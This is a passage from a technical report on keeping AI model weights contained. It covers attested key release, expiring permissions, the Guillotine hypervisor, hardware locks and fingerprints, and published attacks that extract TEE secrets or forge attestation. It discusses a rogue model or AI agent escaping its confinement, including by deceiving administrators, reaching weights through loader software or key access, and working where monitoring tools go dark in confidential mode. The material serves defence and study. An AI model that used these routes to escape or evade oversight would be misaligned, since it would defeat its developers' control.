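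Loading is the slowest part. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, data moved from the processor to the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes per second in confidential mode and 51.6 in normal mode. At those speeds, filling the 183 gigabytes of usable memory on one B200 takes 52 seconds instead of under four. The delay hardly matters for a model that stays loaded for weeks, but it explains the large loss when a server keeps swapping models. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure how long it takes to complete attestation or start the confidential virtual machine, both of which would add time to every restart.

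A developer that serves models with tuned software loses only a few percent of output, so engineering work and running the key service probably cost more than the lost output.

### Control of the release policy

Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that even if the release policy is written correctly, anyone who can edit it can decrypt the model by adding their own machine to the approved list. The security of the arrangement therefore depends on a few administrator accounts and on where the key service runs.

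The most convenient choice is the cloud company's own key service, which can often recognize TEEs without extra work. But an intruder who takes over the developer's administrator account there can find the encrypted weights, change the policy and decrypt them. The cloud company could do the same. A developer can instead run the key service on its own machine, so that the cloud company no longer controls the policy. The developer then has to protect the connection between that machine and the cloud and write software that checks attestations correctly, and a mistake in that software could cause it to accept a false attestation.

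The strictest option puts the key service inside the TEE, so that the key is created there and never leaves. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this. This is difficult in practice because some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the key service has to run without interruption and keep its keys in protected memory, where a power failure could erase them.

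The Weight Custody Manifest divides control between the model's builder and a custodian. Both sign the policy, and the custodian runs the key service. The service uses a policy it already has on file, because a requester could otherwise supply a different one with valid signatures. The choice of custodian is important because if the customer fills that role, the builder is trying to protect the weights from the same party that operates the service releasing the key.

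When a developer finds a flaw in an approved loader, it has to remove that version from the policy's approved list as well as install a new one. Otherwise an attacker can run the old version, pass the check and use the flaw to reach the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend logging every use of the key. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the key service offline except when an approved machine needs to load the weights, to limit opportunities for unexpected requests.

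### Expiring permission and the cost of an outage

Checking a machine only at startup gives the developer little control afterward. The machine holds the key and can keep running the model even if someone later changes the machine or the developer withdraws approval, so designers make permission expire.

Under the Weight Custody Manifest, the TEE must renew its permission at a set interval or stop serving the model and erase the key. Siddique notes that this requires a trustworthy clock, and that a program's record of erasing a key doesn't prove the key is gone from the machine's memory. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (2026) likewise describes key release as a renewable lease that ends when new evidence no longer matches the approved state. It covers models that run in factories, hospitals, vehicles and other places outside the provider's data centers.

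Some of those places have no internet connection, so the provider can't withdraw permission remotely. Microsoft recommends that such sites verify and enforce the rules locally and postpone risky operations if the hardware can't supply acceptable evidence. This gives up much of the containment benefit, because a machine that never has to contact the developer depends on its own hardware and clock, which are in the customer's possession.

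When permission to run a model expires unless renewed, an outage of the key service can stop every copy of the model. Suppose permission lasts an hour and each server renews it every 30 minutes. When the key service fails, every server has between 30 and 60 minutes left. A 20-minute outage stops none of the running servers, though a server that restarts during it can't load the model. An outage of more than an hour stops them all. A machine that the developer wants to cut off can also keep running for up to an hour. A shorter permission period stops a runaway copy sooner but leaves less time to repair the key service.

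Ordinary updates can cause the same kind of failure. A new version of the serving software has a new measurement, and until the required people sign a policy that includes that measurement, the key service will not release the key to any machine that has installed the update. A developer can reduce these risks with backup key services and gradual updates, but each backup service is another place from which someone might obtain the key.

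### A rogue model is already inside

Confidential computing is designed to protect against an attacker who controls everything outside the trusted execution environment (TEE), including the server, its operating system, the network and the storage. A rogue model, however, starts inside the TEE, where its weights are already decrypted and its requests come from software that has passed every check.

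The model can't write out its own weights, because it produces text and has no direct view of them. They can leave only through the software around it. Siddique points out that attestation doesn't remove a function for exporting weights from an approved program. A measurement identifies the program but doesn't show that it is safe. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list other weak points, such as errors in how the loader handles incoming data and tampering with the computers used to write and build it. An AI agent that works on the loader's code, or has an employee's access to the key service, could become an insider threat to the system meant to contain it.

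A model can also do harm without moving its weights. Microsoft acknowledges that protecting a model from its host doesn't limit what the model does through the interfaces it is allowed to use. Its guidance adds a mediator, an ordinary program with fixed rules that sits between the model and its tools. When the model proposes an action, the mediator checks it against a list of permitted actions, limits how often the model may take it and supplies the credentials. Because a permitted action can still be harmful, Microsoft recommends separate approval for anything serious or irreversible.

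A TEE's secrecy can make a rogue model harder to supervise. The TEE turns off debugging tools so that the machine's owner can't use them to read the weights, and Asad and Grunseid found that NVIDIA's tools for tracing GPU activity shut off automatically in confidential mode. The developer can still monitor the model from inside the TEE, but has to build the monitor into the approved software beforehand.

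### Guillotine, a design with the model as the attacker

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) instead assumes that the model actively tries to escape. It proposes a hypervisor, the layer of software and hardware that controls what a guest program can reach, to contain such a model. Guillotine runs the model's ordinary code on one set of processor cores and the supervising software on another. The model's cores have no physical connection to the supervisor's memory, so the model cannot study the system that confines it. The supervisor can pause the model's cores, read their memory and erase any hidden state. It also prevents the running model from adding new executable code.

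The model has to write a request to shared memory to use a network, a disk or even a GPU. The supervisor examines the request and carries it out if it seems reasonable. A separate detector looks for misbehavior, but Mickens and colleagues mostly leave open how it would do so.

There are six levels of isolation. At the least restrictive, the model can exchange data with the outside world under supervision. At the next two, the supervisor limits the model's communications or cuts them off entirely while leaving its memory open to inspection. The last three are physical: disconnecting the power and network cables, damaging the cables so that someone has to replace them, and destroying the equipment by fire, flooding or other means. The supervising software can tighten the isolation on its own but can't loosen it. Any three of the seven human administrators can vote to tighten it, but five must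 agree to loosen it, so a model that has deceived or recruited a few of them still can't obtain more freedom. A similar vote could protect a service that releases model keys against a single compromised administrator.

Guillotine also uses attestation. Before loading a model, the control console checks that the destination has genuine Guillotine hardware and software. The console and the supervisor then exchange regular signals, and if either stops receiving them, the system disconnects itself and powers down. This makes the model dependent on its console, much as an expiring key would, but an interruption is harder to recover from because restarting the system requires reconnecting cables and, under the voting rule, getting five administrators to agree.

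Mickens and colleagues have published neither a prototype of Guillotine nor any measurements. Guillotine could slow a model considerably. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, adding about 12 microseconds to each GPU command cut the output of standard software by a third, and Guillotine's supervisor would have to inspect each request as well. Guillotine also does nothing to disable a copy of the model that gets out. Unless the developer has encrypted the weights, they will run on any sufficiently powerful machine. Attested key release could prevent this, but it relies on a TEE to keep outside software from reading the model's memory, and Guillotine's supervisor needs to read all of that memory. The supervisor would therefore have to run inside the TEE, where a flaw in it could expose the weights.

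## Experiments that tie a model to particular chips

Attested key release needs a key server, a way to reach it and a chip with a trusted execution environment (TEE). A hardware lock can work without these because it builds the restriction into the weights. Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024) tested several such locks in *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*. The researchers assume a thief who has the locked weights and the model's architecture but not the approved hardware. They warn that none of their mechanisms "on their own provide security", because an attacker with enough skill, time and access could get around them. They intend the locks to supplement encryption and TEEs, or to be used where those are impractical.

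### What counts as a lock

Clifford and colleagues define locks with two measurements. P(m, h) is how well model m performs on hardware h, on a scale where 0 means random guessing and 1 is the best possible. T(m, h) is how long the model takes to run. A locked model L(m) has to behave almost like the original on every approved chip a:

P(L(m), a) ≈ P(m, a) and T(L(m), a) ≈ T(m, a)

On every other chip u, a soft lock has to make the model much worse or much slower:

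P(L(m), u) ≪ P(m, u) or T(L(m), u) ≫ T(m, u)

A hard lock has to reduce the model to guessing on those chips, so that P(L(m), u) ≈ 0.

A soft lock that only slows a model may be enough to make piracy unprofitable, but it does not contain an escaped agent, which can keep running at half speed.

### Soft locks that punish compression

Developers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run. One method, pruning, sets a share of the weights to zero. Some chips have circuits that skip the zeros and so finish sooner, while others gain little. Clifford and colleagues fine-tuned models so that pruning would ruin them, using this training loss:

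ℒ(f(x, p₁), y) + λ (ε − ℒ(f(x, p₂), y))²

Here x is an input, y is the correct answer, f(x, p) is the model's output after pruning a share p of its weights, and ℒ measures the error. The first term is the ordinary training loss at the permitted pruning level, p₁. The second is the squared difference between the error at the forbidden level, p₂, and a high target, ε, so minimizing it pushes the error toward that target. λ sets how much the second term counts.

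Clifford and colleagues used λ = 1 and ε = 5. With cross-entropy, the usual measure of classification error, a model that guesses evenly among ten classes scores about 2.3, so a target of 5 trains the pruned model to be confidently wrong.

In these tests the permitted version was the full, unpruned model. ResNet18, a small image-recognition network, kept 93% accuracy on CIFAR10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. When pruned by half, it lost 83 percentage points, leaving it at 10%, the accuracy of random guessing. The last column of the table shows how much accuracy a model without a lock lost from the same pruning.

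| Model and task | Forbidden pruning level | Accuracy in permitted setting | Points lost with lock | Points lost without lock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR10 | 5% | 89% | 67 | 0 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR10 | 25% | 93% | 83 | 0 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR10 | 50% | 93% | 83 | 6 |
| BERT, judging the sentiment of sentences | 50% | 92% | 43 | 3 |
| BERT, judging whether sentences are grammatical | 25% | 84% | 53 | 1 |
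| BERT, judging whether sentences are grammatical | 50% | 83% | 53 | 53 |

BERT is an early language model, tiny by current standards. The lock added nothing in the last row, because pruning by half ruined the unlocked model just as badly.

The damage is greatest near the forbidden pruning level. A developer who doesn't know how far a thief will prune can forbid the 5% level. In the ResNet tests on CIFAR10, this also spoiled the model at every level high enough to save time. It can also reduce accuracy in the permitted setting. ResNet50, a larger relative of ResNet18, lost ten points on a flower-recognition task.

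Clifford and colleagues used a similar loss against quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A ResNet18 meant for 16-bit numbers kept 90% accuracy and lost 62 or 72 points when converted to 8-bit integers, depending on the 16-bit format. One lock, meant to permit 8-bit integers and forbid 8-bit floating-point numbers, failed. The model reached only 47% accuracy in the permitted format and lost six more points in the forbidden one, apparently because the two formats were too similar for the training to separate.

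A thief with suitable training data can also try to retrain the locked model. When the lock forbade 50% pruning, retraining ResNet models recovered most of the lost accuracy in about five passes through the training data. The retrained models remained less accurate than an unlocked model when the lock forbade 5% or 25% pruning. Another attack, which needed no retraining and far less computation, recovered much of the accuracy in some configurations and hardly any in others, so a developer would have to test each lock before relying on it.

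The thief can also leave the model in its permitted form and accept that it runs more slowly. To measure the slowdown, Clifford and colleagues ran OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion weights, on an NVIDIA A6000. Imitating the missing hardware support in software cut prompt-reading speed from 4,692 to 2,468 tokens per second for pruning, and from 3,505 to 1,865 for quantization. A thief could make up the difference by using about twice as many chips. These results may overstate the slowdown, because the pruning test used a model with 99.5% of its weights set to zero, far more than in any of the accuracy tests.

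All the soft-lock training ran on one type of GPU, with software simulating the number formats. The accuracy results therefore compare settings that different chips would favor. They don't come from moving a locked model from an approved chip to a different one.

### Fingerprints for hard locks

A hard lock uses a property of the chip as a key. The developer measures the property, turns it into a number called a fingerprint, uses the fingerprint to scramble the weights and stores only the scrambled version. Each time the approved chip loads the model, it reproduces the fingerprint and uses it to unscramble the weights in memory. Clifford and colleagues consider three properties.

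| Fingerprint | What it identifies | Entropy | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles | A group of GPU models, with their software version | At most 20 bits | Under 0.1% |
| Rounding errors | Usually one or a few GPU models, with their software version | At most 2 bits per convolution, if based on convolutions | About 5% (estimate) |
| Start-up state of memory (SRAM PUF) | An individual chip | Over 256 bits | About 5% (estimate) |

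The clock fingerprint is the number of cycles a GPU needs for a fixed series of simple calculations, written as five hexadecimal digits. Newer GPUs tended to give the same number every time, while two older ones gave a range. But different GPU models often shared a number. In the larger of two published sets of readings, 17 models with various software versions produced only ten values. An H100's number also changed after a software update, which would lock out its rightful user.

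Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so they round their results. The order in which they add numbers affects the last digits, and that order varies between chips and software libraries. Clifford and colleagues ran the same calculation on many GPUs and condensed the accumulated rounding error into a hash. GPUs of the same model running the same software version produced the same hash, which usually changed after a software update. Earlier research had found at most four distinguishable results for a single convolution, an operation common in image networks. Each convolution therefore gives at most two bits of information, and less in practice because the choices that determine the results tend to be correlated.

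A physically unclonable function (PUF) can distinguish two chips of the same model. Each cell in SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor, settles at 0 or 1 when the power comes on, and tiny manufacturing differences make most cells tend toward one value. Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen (2015), in *Investigating SRAM PUFs in large CPUs and GPUs*, read 490,800 of the 491,520 bytes of shared memory in each GPU they examined on NVIDIA's GTX 295, a consumer graphics card. Restarting a GPU produced a similar but not identical pattern of start-up values, even after they had overwritten the memory, while another GPU of the same type had a different pattern.

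The pattern varies slightly between readings, so it can't be used directly as a key. A fuzzy extractor uses error correction to derive the same key from each noisy reading. Clifford and colleagues propose this arrangement, but they take the entropy figure from the 2015 work and report no memory readings of their own.

*Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (Li and Merchant, 2026) reviews 37 designs that obtain PUF fingerprints from existing chips through software alone. In the SRAM designs, two chips typically differed in 43–51% of their bits, while repeated readings of the same chip differed in less than 10%, so chips are easy to tell apart. But most of these designs can read the pattern only at startup. Designs that provoke timing errors in a processor respond within microseconds, but nobody has demonstrated one on an unmodified commercial processor. Only a few of the 37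 studies measured how much entropy remained after error correction, so a developer can't assume that a new chip will supply 256 usable bits.

### How much guessing a fingerprint can withstand

Entropy measures how hard something is to predict. A fingerprint with b bits of entropy is as hard to guess as a number drawn at random from 2ᵇ possibilities. Clifford and colleagues locked a ResNet18 with AES, a standard encryption method, and put the processor time needed to try every possible fingerprint at

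0.3 × 2ᵇ seconds

A 20-bit fingerprint has 1,048,576 possible values, so trying them all takes about 315,000 seconds, or 3.6 days. A thousand processors sharing the work could finish in about five minutes. The computing would cost a few dollars at ordinary cloud prices, well within the $1,000 that RAND allows its weakest class of attacker. With 256 bits, the same search would take about 10⁶⁹ years, so no increase in computing power would make guessing practical.

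The formula would give larger numbers for a larger model, because each guess takes longer. Clifford and colleagues also tested two scrambling methods that make wrong guesses harder to recognize. With plain AES, a wrong guess produces weights with obviously wrong statistics. The other two methods always produce plausible weights, so the attacker has to run the model to check each guess. On ResNet18, these methods increased the attack time to 1.3 × 2ᵇ and 2.7 × 2ᵇ seconds, or about 16 and 33 days for 20 bits. Clifford and colleagues expect a bigger advantage on bigger models, which take more computation to run.

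Still, each extra bit of entropy doubles the work of guessing the key, so making every guess a thousand times slower adds only as much protection as about ten more bits. With guesses slowed this much, a 20-bit lock would take one processor ten years to break, but a thousand processors would need only 3.6 days. In ordinary cryptography the designer would choose a longer key, but here the chip limits the length. A developer can still combine several fingerprints to extend it.

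The clock fingerprint is weaker than even the 20-bit calculation implies, because 20 bits is only the length of the number. If the ten values from the published readings were the only ones in use, an attacker would need at most ten guesses. An attacker with access to another GPU of the approved model wouldn't need to guess at all. Rounding errors have the same weakness. These two fingerprints can restrict a model to a kind of chip but not to the developer's own machines, because any customer can buy or rent the same kind of chip.

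### Training a model around a secret key

A model can also be tied to a key deliberately stored in a chip. In *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*, Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020) proposed training a network to depend on such a key, which they call a hardware-protected neural network (HPNN). Each bit of the key determines whether the chip reverses the sign of the value entering a particular neuron. Training adjusts the weights to suit those reversals, so the developer can publish them and still expect them to work only on chips that contain the key. Chakraborty and colleagues reported that accuracy fell by 73 to 80% without the key, and that the protection resisted an attempt to repair the model by fine-tuning.

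An attacker who could use an approved device was able to break the lock. In *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) assumed that the attacker had the published weights and could send inputs to a working device, but couldn't read the key inside it. They recovered the complete key in all 12 of their tests, which covered four networks and keys of 32 to 196 bits. The quickest test took 0.18 seconds and 156 queries. The slowest took under two hours on one workstation, and no test needed more than about 123,000 queries. A 196-bit key is too long to guess, but its length didn't protect it because the attacker could work it out from the device's outputs.

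Their tests also showed that wrong keys disrupted larger networks much less than small ones. On the two smallest networks, the longest wrong keys reduced accuracy from over 98% to 16% or less. ResNet18's average accuracy was at least 94.9% with a wrong key, compared with 95.2% with the right one. The accuracy of a vision transformer with 12 attention blocks stayed at 98.0% or higher, compared with 98.9% originally. The keys probably controlled too few neurons to disrupt the larger networks.

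In *Edge Deep Learning Model Protection via Neuron Authorization* (2023), Chen, Zheng and colleagues replaced the key with "passwords", secret values that certain neurons must take for the model to work. They trained the model on correct labels with the passwords in place and on wrong labels without them. The method reduced accuracy by about 1% in tests on small networks. However, the passwords are ordinary data, so a thief who finds them can copy them along with the model. The protection therefore still depends on hardware that can keep them secret.

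### A key lock on language models

Tests of such locks on large language models are rare. *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), from the group that broke HPNN, describes locking four models with roughly four to eight billion weights. Li and colleagues first applied the HPNN method, and in most configurations a wrong key caused only slight damage. Large language models contain a lot of redundancy. They cite an experiment in which removing a quarter of the layers of a 13-billion-weight model hurt it only a little.

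LLA therefore targets the few neurons in a language model that produce abnormally large values, which matter far more than the rest. It finds those neurons in an early block of the model and shuffles their outputs, and only the key in an approved chip can restore the order. Before shuffling, it mixes the values together so that an attacker can't regain most of the performance by finding just the important ones. A wrong key made all four models unusable in every configuration. When Li and colleagues chose the neurons or the block at random instead, the models lost little performance.

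Locking a model with a 7,168-bit key added less than 0.1% to the number of calculations, and the developer can lock an existing model without retraining it. The approved chip needs a small extra circuit to restore the order. All the experiments ran on a workstation with one ordinary GPU, so they tested the lock's mathematics but not a manufactured chip.

Li and colleagues then attacked their own lock, again allowing the attacker to query an approved device. With 256 protected neurons, the best attack returned up to 86% of them to their correct positions. With 8,192, it returned at most 38%, and the models remained damaged. Each attempt was limited to two hours, but someone who had stolen a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars could afford to continue for months and use many more GPUs. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that an attacker with enough computing power might train a substitute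 for the whole protected block. The result shows that a lock can disable a language model of this size, but not how long it would delay a well-funded thief.

### Chips with the model built in

Taalas, a Canadian startup, has gone further and built a model, the openly released Llama 3.1 8B, into the circuits of its first chip, the HC1. According to CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026), the chip runs only that model, although users can change how much text it processes at once and add small sets of extra weights to adapt it. Willison's *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* (2026) quotes the company as describing the built-in weights as a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit numbers. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that AMD, one of the largest chip designers, has since bought Taalas.

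Taalas designed the chip for speed and low cost, not containment. The chip depends on Llama, but anyone can download the model's weights and run them on other hardware.

This design could offer some containment if the model were secret. A server would need no weight file that an intruder or an agent could send over the network, so a thief would have to take the chips or recover the weights from their circuits. But stolen chips would work anywhere with power unless they also checked for permission. The developer would still have the original weights from training, and the chip's designers and manufacturers would need them in some form. If the developer discovered dangerous behavior, it could do little to change a model already fixed in silicon. Size is also an obstacle, since the HC1 holds eight billion weights and a model with a trillion would fill 125 such chips.

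### Large systems and approved machines

Experiments on small models are good evidence about some parts of a lock. The difficulty of guessing a fingerprint depends mainly on its entropy, so a weak fingerprint remains weak whatever model it protects. A successful attack on a small model also disproves a claim that the method is secure in general. A lock's effect on performance carries over to larger models much less reliably. HPNN, for example, failed to disable larger networks. Nobody has published a test of these locks on a frontier model, and the amount of retraining needed to repair ResNet18 is little guide to how much a frontier model would need.

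Frontier models also run on many chips at once, which creates problems that don't appear in a test on one GPU. Clifford and colleagues suggest combining the PUFs of several devices into one fingerprint. If a model needed correct readings from all 72 GPUs in a rack, and each reading failed independently 5% of the time, all 72 would succeed only about 2.5% of the time. Stronger error correction or repeated readings could fix this, but repeating an SRAM reading generally means restarting the chip. Replacing a broken GPU would also change the fingerprint, so the developer would have to lock the weights again for that rack. With attested key release, the developer can instead keep one encrypted file and add the new machine to a list.

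Clifford and colleagues raise a related problem with aging chips, minor hardware revisions and driver updates. They suggest making locks tolerate small differences, but a lock that tolerates more differences will open for more fingerprints.

The greatest gap concerns attackers who can already use the approved hardware. Clifford and colleagues exclude people with physical access to it, but a rogue model already runs on an approved machine, and an insider who wants to copy the model already has access to one. Li and Merchant point out that someone who controls a device's operating system or firmware may be able to record its PUF responses and replay them later. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, so it is much easier to smuggle out than terabytes of weights. Whether an agent could obtain the key depends on its privileges. Code confined to a separate sandbox shouldn't be able to query the GPU that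 runs the model, but an agent that maintains the serving software might.

An attacker on an approved machine may not need the key either, because the hard lock restores the original weights in memory whenever the model loads. SCCH (2024), an Austrian research center that works on copy protection for industrial machines, found that encrypting only part of a network left it open to fine-tuning attacks, which it considers a major threat. Encrypting all the weights prevents those attacks but leaves the decrypted copy in memory exposed. For attackers this strong, Clifford and colleagues would add existing protections such as TEEs. These may not be enough against someone with physical access. According to *CloakLM*, such an attacker can recover readable weights from a GPU's memory even when confidential computing is switched on.

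## Laboratory attacks on trusted execution environments

Attested key release works only while nobody can extract secrets from the trusted execution environment (TEE) or forge its signed statements. Since 2018, researchers have done both on commercial processors, mostly in attacks on Intel's SGX, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP. SGX protects a single program, or part of one. TDX and SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. Intel plans to phase out SGX in favor of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

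### Reading a machine's secrets and forging its approval

An attacker who reads a machine's protected memory gets whatever the machine holds at the time. If it has loaded a model, this may include the weights or the key that decrypts them. The same key decrypts every copy of that encrypted file. A timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted a model's weights by observing encrypted memory. To carry out such an attack, however, an attacker needs access to a machine that the developer has already approved.

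An attacker who extracts a chip's attestation key, the secret it uses to sign statements, can sign false ones on any computer. The key server then receives a valid signature and an approved measurement, so it sends the key for the weights to an unprotected machine. If the release policy accepts every chip of a certain type, the attacker can use one bought second-hand and never go near the developer's machines, which makes key extraction a class break. *πCreds* (2026), a proposal for digital credentials that also relies on TEEs, acknowledges that extracting the key "completely invalidates attestation guarantees".

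Some attacks forge a statement by making a genuine chip sign a false measurement, without extracting any key, so that malicious software passes for the approved loader. The forgery works only on the machine under attack, but one machine is enough for a thief to receive the weights.

### Early attacks on SGX

Foreshadow, which Jo Van Bulck and colleagues published in 2018, needed only software running on the same computer. It read SGX-protected memory and recovered the machine's attestation key. Intel responded with new microcode (the adjustable low-level instructions inside a processor) and new attestation keys for updated machines.

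*Lessons Learned from Blockchain Applications of Trusted Execution Environments* (2022) points out that many flaws of this sort come from features that make modern processors fast, so the flaws affect almost every TEE product. Others are mistakes. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes one, the ÆPIC Leak of 2022, in which an error in Intel's microcode let an attacker extract secrets and forge attestations using only software.

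In *SGX.Fail* (2022), Stephan van Schaik and colleagues examined how long products stayed exposed after such a flaw became public. Using the ÆPIC Leak, they obtained the master key of Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its users' data encrypted and that still let machines without a fix join. A fix protects a shared secret only once verifiers refuse machines that haven't installed it.

### Attacks through the memory modules

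Most of a server's memory sits in modules outside the processor, so a TEE has to encrypt what it stores there. The version of SGX for personal computers encrypted the same data differently each time and checked that nobody had put old data back. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, explains that Intel dropped both protections on servers to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Since 2024, researchers have exploited this weakness in Intel's and AMD's server products. Most of their attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

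| Attack | Products | Access, besides control of the server's software | Equipment | What the researchers obtained | Vendors' reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | AMD SEV-SNP | Brief physical; in some cases none | $10 | Access to protected memory | AMD issued a partial fix |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, with older DDR4 memory | Brief physical | $50 | Access to protected memory | Out of scope |
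| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Lasting physical | Under $1,000 | An attestation key | Out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with current DDR5 memory | Lasting physical | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys on Intel; a program's signing keys on AMD | Out of scope |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | One brief visit | $159 | Protected memory and forged attestation on TDX | Both coordinated the disclosure |

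SecurityWeek reported the costs of BadRAM and Battering RAM. WireTap took 45 minutes to extract its key, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. WireTap's discoverers told The Hacker News (2025) that the key lets anyone "masquerade as genuine SGX hardware".

In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues extracted Intel attestation keys from fully updated machines that Intel's own service rated as trustworthy. They used second-hand electronics, tweezers and a simple soldering iron, whereas earlier researchers had put the cost of intercepting memory traffic at about $170,000. On AMD's newest processors, they recovered the signing keys of a program inside a protected virtual machine but don't report extracting AMD's attestation key, so the paper demonstrates a class break only for Intel.

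*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor et al., 2026) makes the attack cheaper and faster to set up. It describes a board that someone can install in minutes, after which the attacker does everything else in software. The parts cost $159, not counting research and assembly, and the designs are public, so others can skip much of the research. TDX has an optional stronger setting that would stop the attacker from reading another customer's virtual machine. It doesn't stop attackers from forging the measurement of their own virtual machine, and the forgery is all that someone trying to run stolen weights needs.

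All of this equipment fits within the $1,000 budget of the weakest class of attacker on RAND's scale. Chuang and colleagues think hobbyists could carry out their attack, though developing it took specialists.

### Attacks through software in 2026

Other attacks require only control of the host, not changes to the memory modules. Confidential computing treats the host's hypervisor and startup firmware as potentially hostile. But on AMD's processors, both can still configure the links between parts of the chip, including those the security processor uses to set up SEV-SNP. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* traces a family of attacks, including Fabricked, Staleus and Mior, to this conflict.

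| Attack on AMD SEV-SNP | Control needed | What the researchers obtained | AMD's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and startup firmware | Protected memory and forged attestation | Issued a fix |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | Reading and writing inside a fully attested virtual machine | Accepted it as in scope and issued an advisory |
| Mior | Hypervisor, startup firmware and a device such as a graphics card | Protected memory and forged attestation | Released security firmware; planned platform firmware for December |
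| Skyfall | Hypervisor | Processor contents, including a disk-encryption key | Released microcode; planned platform firmware for November |
| BadFuse, on EPYC Milan processors | Full control of the host and its stored firmware | The root secret behind the chip's attestation keys | Saw no need for action |

These attacks need no special equipment beyond the server, and some are very reliable. *Staleus* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) reports a 100% success rate on AMD's Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors. Mior worked in all 1,000 attempts, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The researchers tested Mior on a single Zen 5 processor, after modifying the startup firmware to leave certain settings unlocked. AMD's threat model covers such changes because it treats the firmware as untrusted. The need for a graphics card is no obstacle on a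 server for AI models, which has many of them.

Skyfall recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine that the researchers had arranged to pause at the right moment. They say a real attacker could instead use a known technique to wait for such a moment. *StackWarp*, by Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues, describes another attack that lets a hostile host interfere with a program running inside SEV-SNP.

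Intel's TDX has had flaws of this kind too. In August 2026, Intel (2026) released firmware for three that its own employees had found. Exploiting them required privileged access to the host and a complex attack. Google Cloud warned in its *Security bulletins* that TDX flaws disclosed the same day as Intel's release could let a hostile host bypass attestation checks or decrypt protected memory. Google had already updated its servers.

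### How far forged attestation reached GPUs

A key server for a large model also has to check the GPUs. Chuang and colleagues ran AI workloads with no TEE protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation, without extracting a key from an NVIDIA GPU. They used a stolen Intel key to forge the processor's statement and presented a genuine NVIDIA statement from a different computer. One of the two applications they tested was a front end for a language model.

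The test ran on dstack, a toolkit for running software in TDX, and the result depends partly on how a system links the processor's attestation to the GPU's. If a trustworthy TEE on the processor checks that the GPU attestation came from its own GPU, an attestation borrowed from another GPU should fail. But an attacker with a stolen Intel key controls the supposed TEE and can make it confirm any GPU as its own. GPU attestation therefore adds little when the verifier relies on the processor for this link.

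Attackers can also exploit the connection to an attested machine. A team led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can divert a client's connection to a compromised machine that the client accepts as the legitimate one, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The researchers tested seven ways of tying attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The protocol checks which software is running but not where it is running. Developers are better protected if they encrypt the key to the weights with a public key from the signed attestation statement, but only while the secrets in the chip that produced the statement remain secure.

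### What revocation and updates can repair

A chip manufacturer can revoke the certificate of a chip whose key has leaked, and careful verifiers will then reject the chip's statements. This works only if the manufacturer learns of the leak. A thief who has extracted a key from a privately owned chip has no reason to announce it, and statements forged with it look genuine.

Firmware updates can make a stolen key obsolete without anyone knowing about the theft. AMD derives each chip's attestation key from a root secret s that is unique to the chip and from the firmware version v, a number from 0 to 255. Simplified to a single layer of firmware, the calculation starts from

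kᵥ = H²⁵⁵⁻ᵛ(s)

Here H is a one-way hash function, and the exponent is the number of times the chip applies it. The chip applies it 245 times for version 10 and 244 times for version 11. Someone who steals k₁₀ can hash it again to get k₉, but can't work backward to k₁₁. If the developer installs version 11 and the key server stops accepting older versions, the stolen key is useless.

The scheme fails if someone obtains s, because every firmware version's key can be derived from it. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used software alone to obtain s on EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with SEV-SNP. They could then forge statements for any firmware version, including the newest.

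AMD's response doesn't rule out the attack, because an attacker who controls the host can reinstall older, vulnerable firmware, and AMD can't change the startup code built into the chip. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls the attack's opening stage a legacy problem that modern firmware has prevented since 2021. AMD also told Shen and Qin that one of its experts saw no need to act on BadFuse, the stage that extracts the secret, because it depends on that older flaw. A cautious developer would have to set the key server to reject all Milan processors, or at least those whose history the developer doesn't know.

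Updates don't protect against TEE.fail either. Intel has indicated that new microcode can't change how its current processors encrypt memory, according to Chuang and colleagues. They recommend checking that a machine is in a secure data center, or accepting only specific processors known to be in safe places. Operators of several blockchain systems are introducing such measures. *TEE Anchor* (2026) considers it currently unrealistic to wait for better hardware and proposes that the organization running a machine also vouch for it.

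Strict host dependency requires a list of specific approved processors. A key extracted from a second-hand chip is then rejected because that chip isn't on the list. The attacker has to break one of the listed machines, and breaking one processor no longer defeats the protection for every processor of the same type. The list makes deployment less flexible, since the developer has to update it whenever someone replaces a processor and can't simply rent more machines of the same type.

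### The dispute over physical attacks

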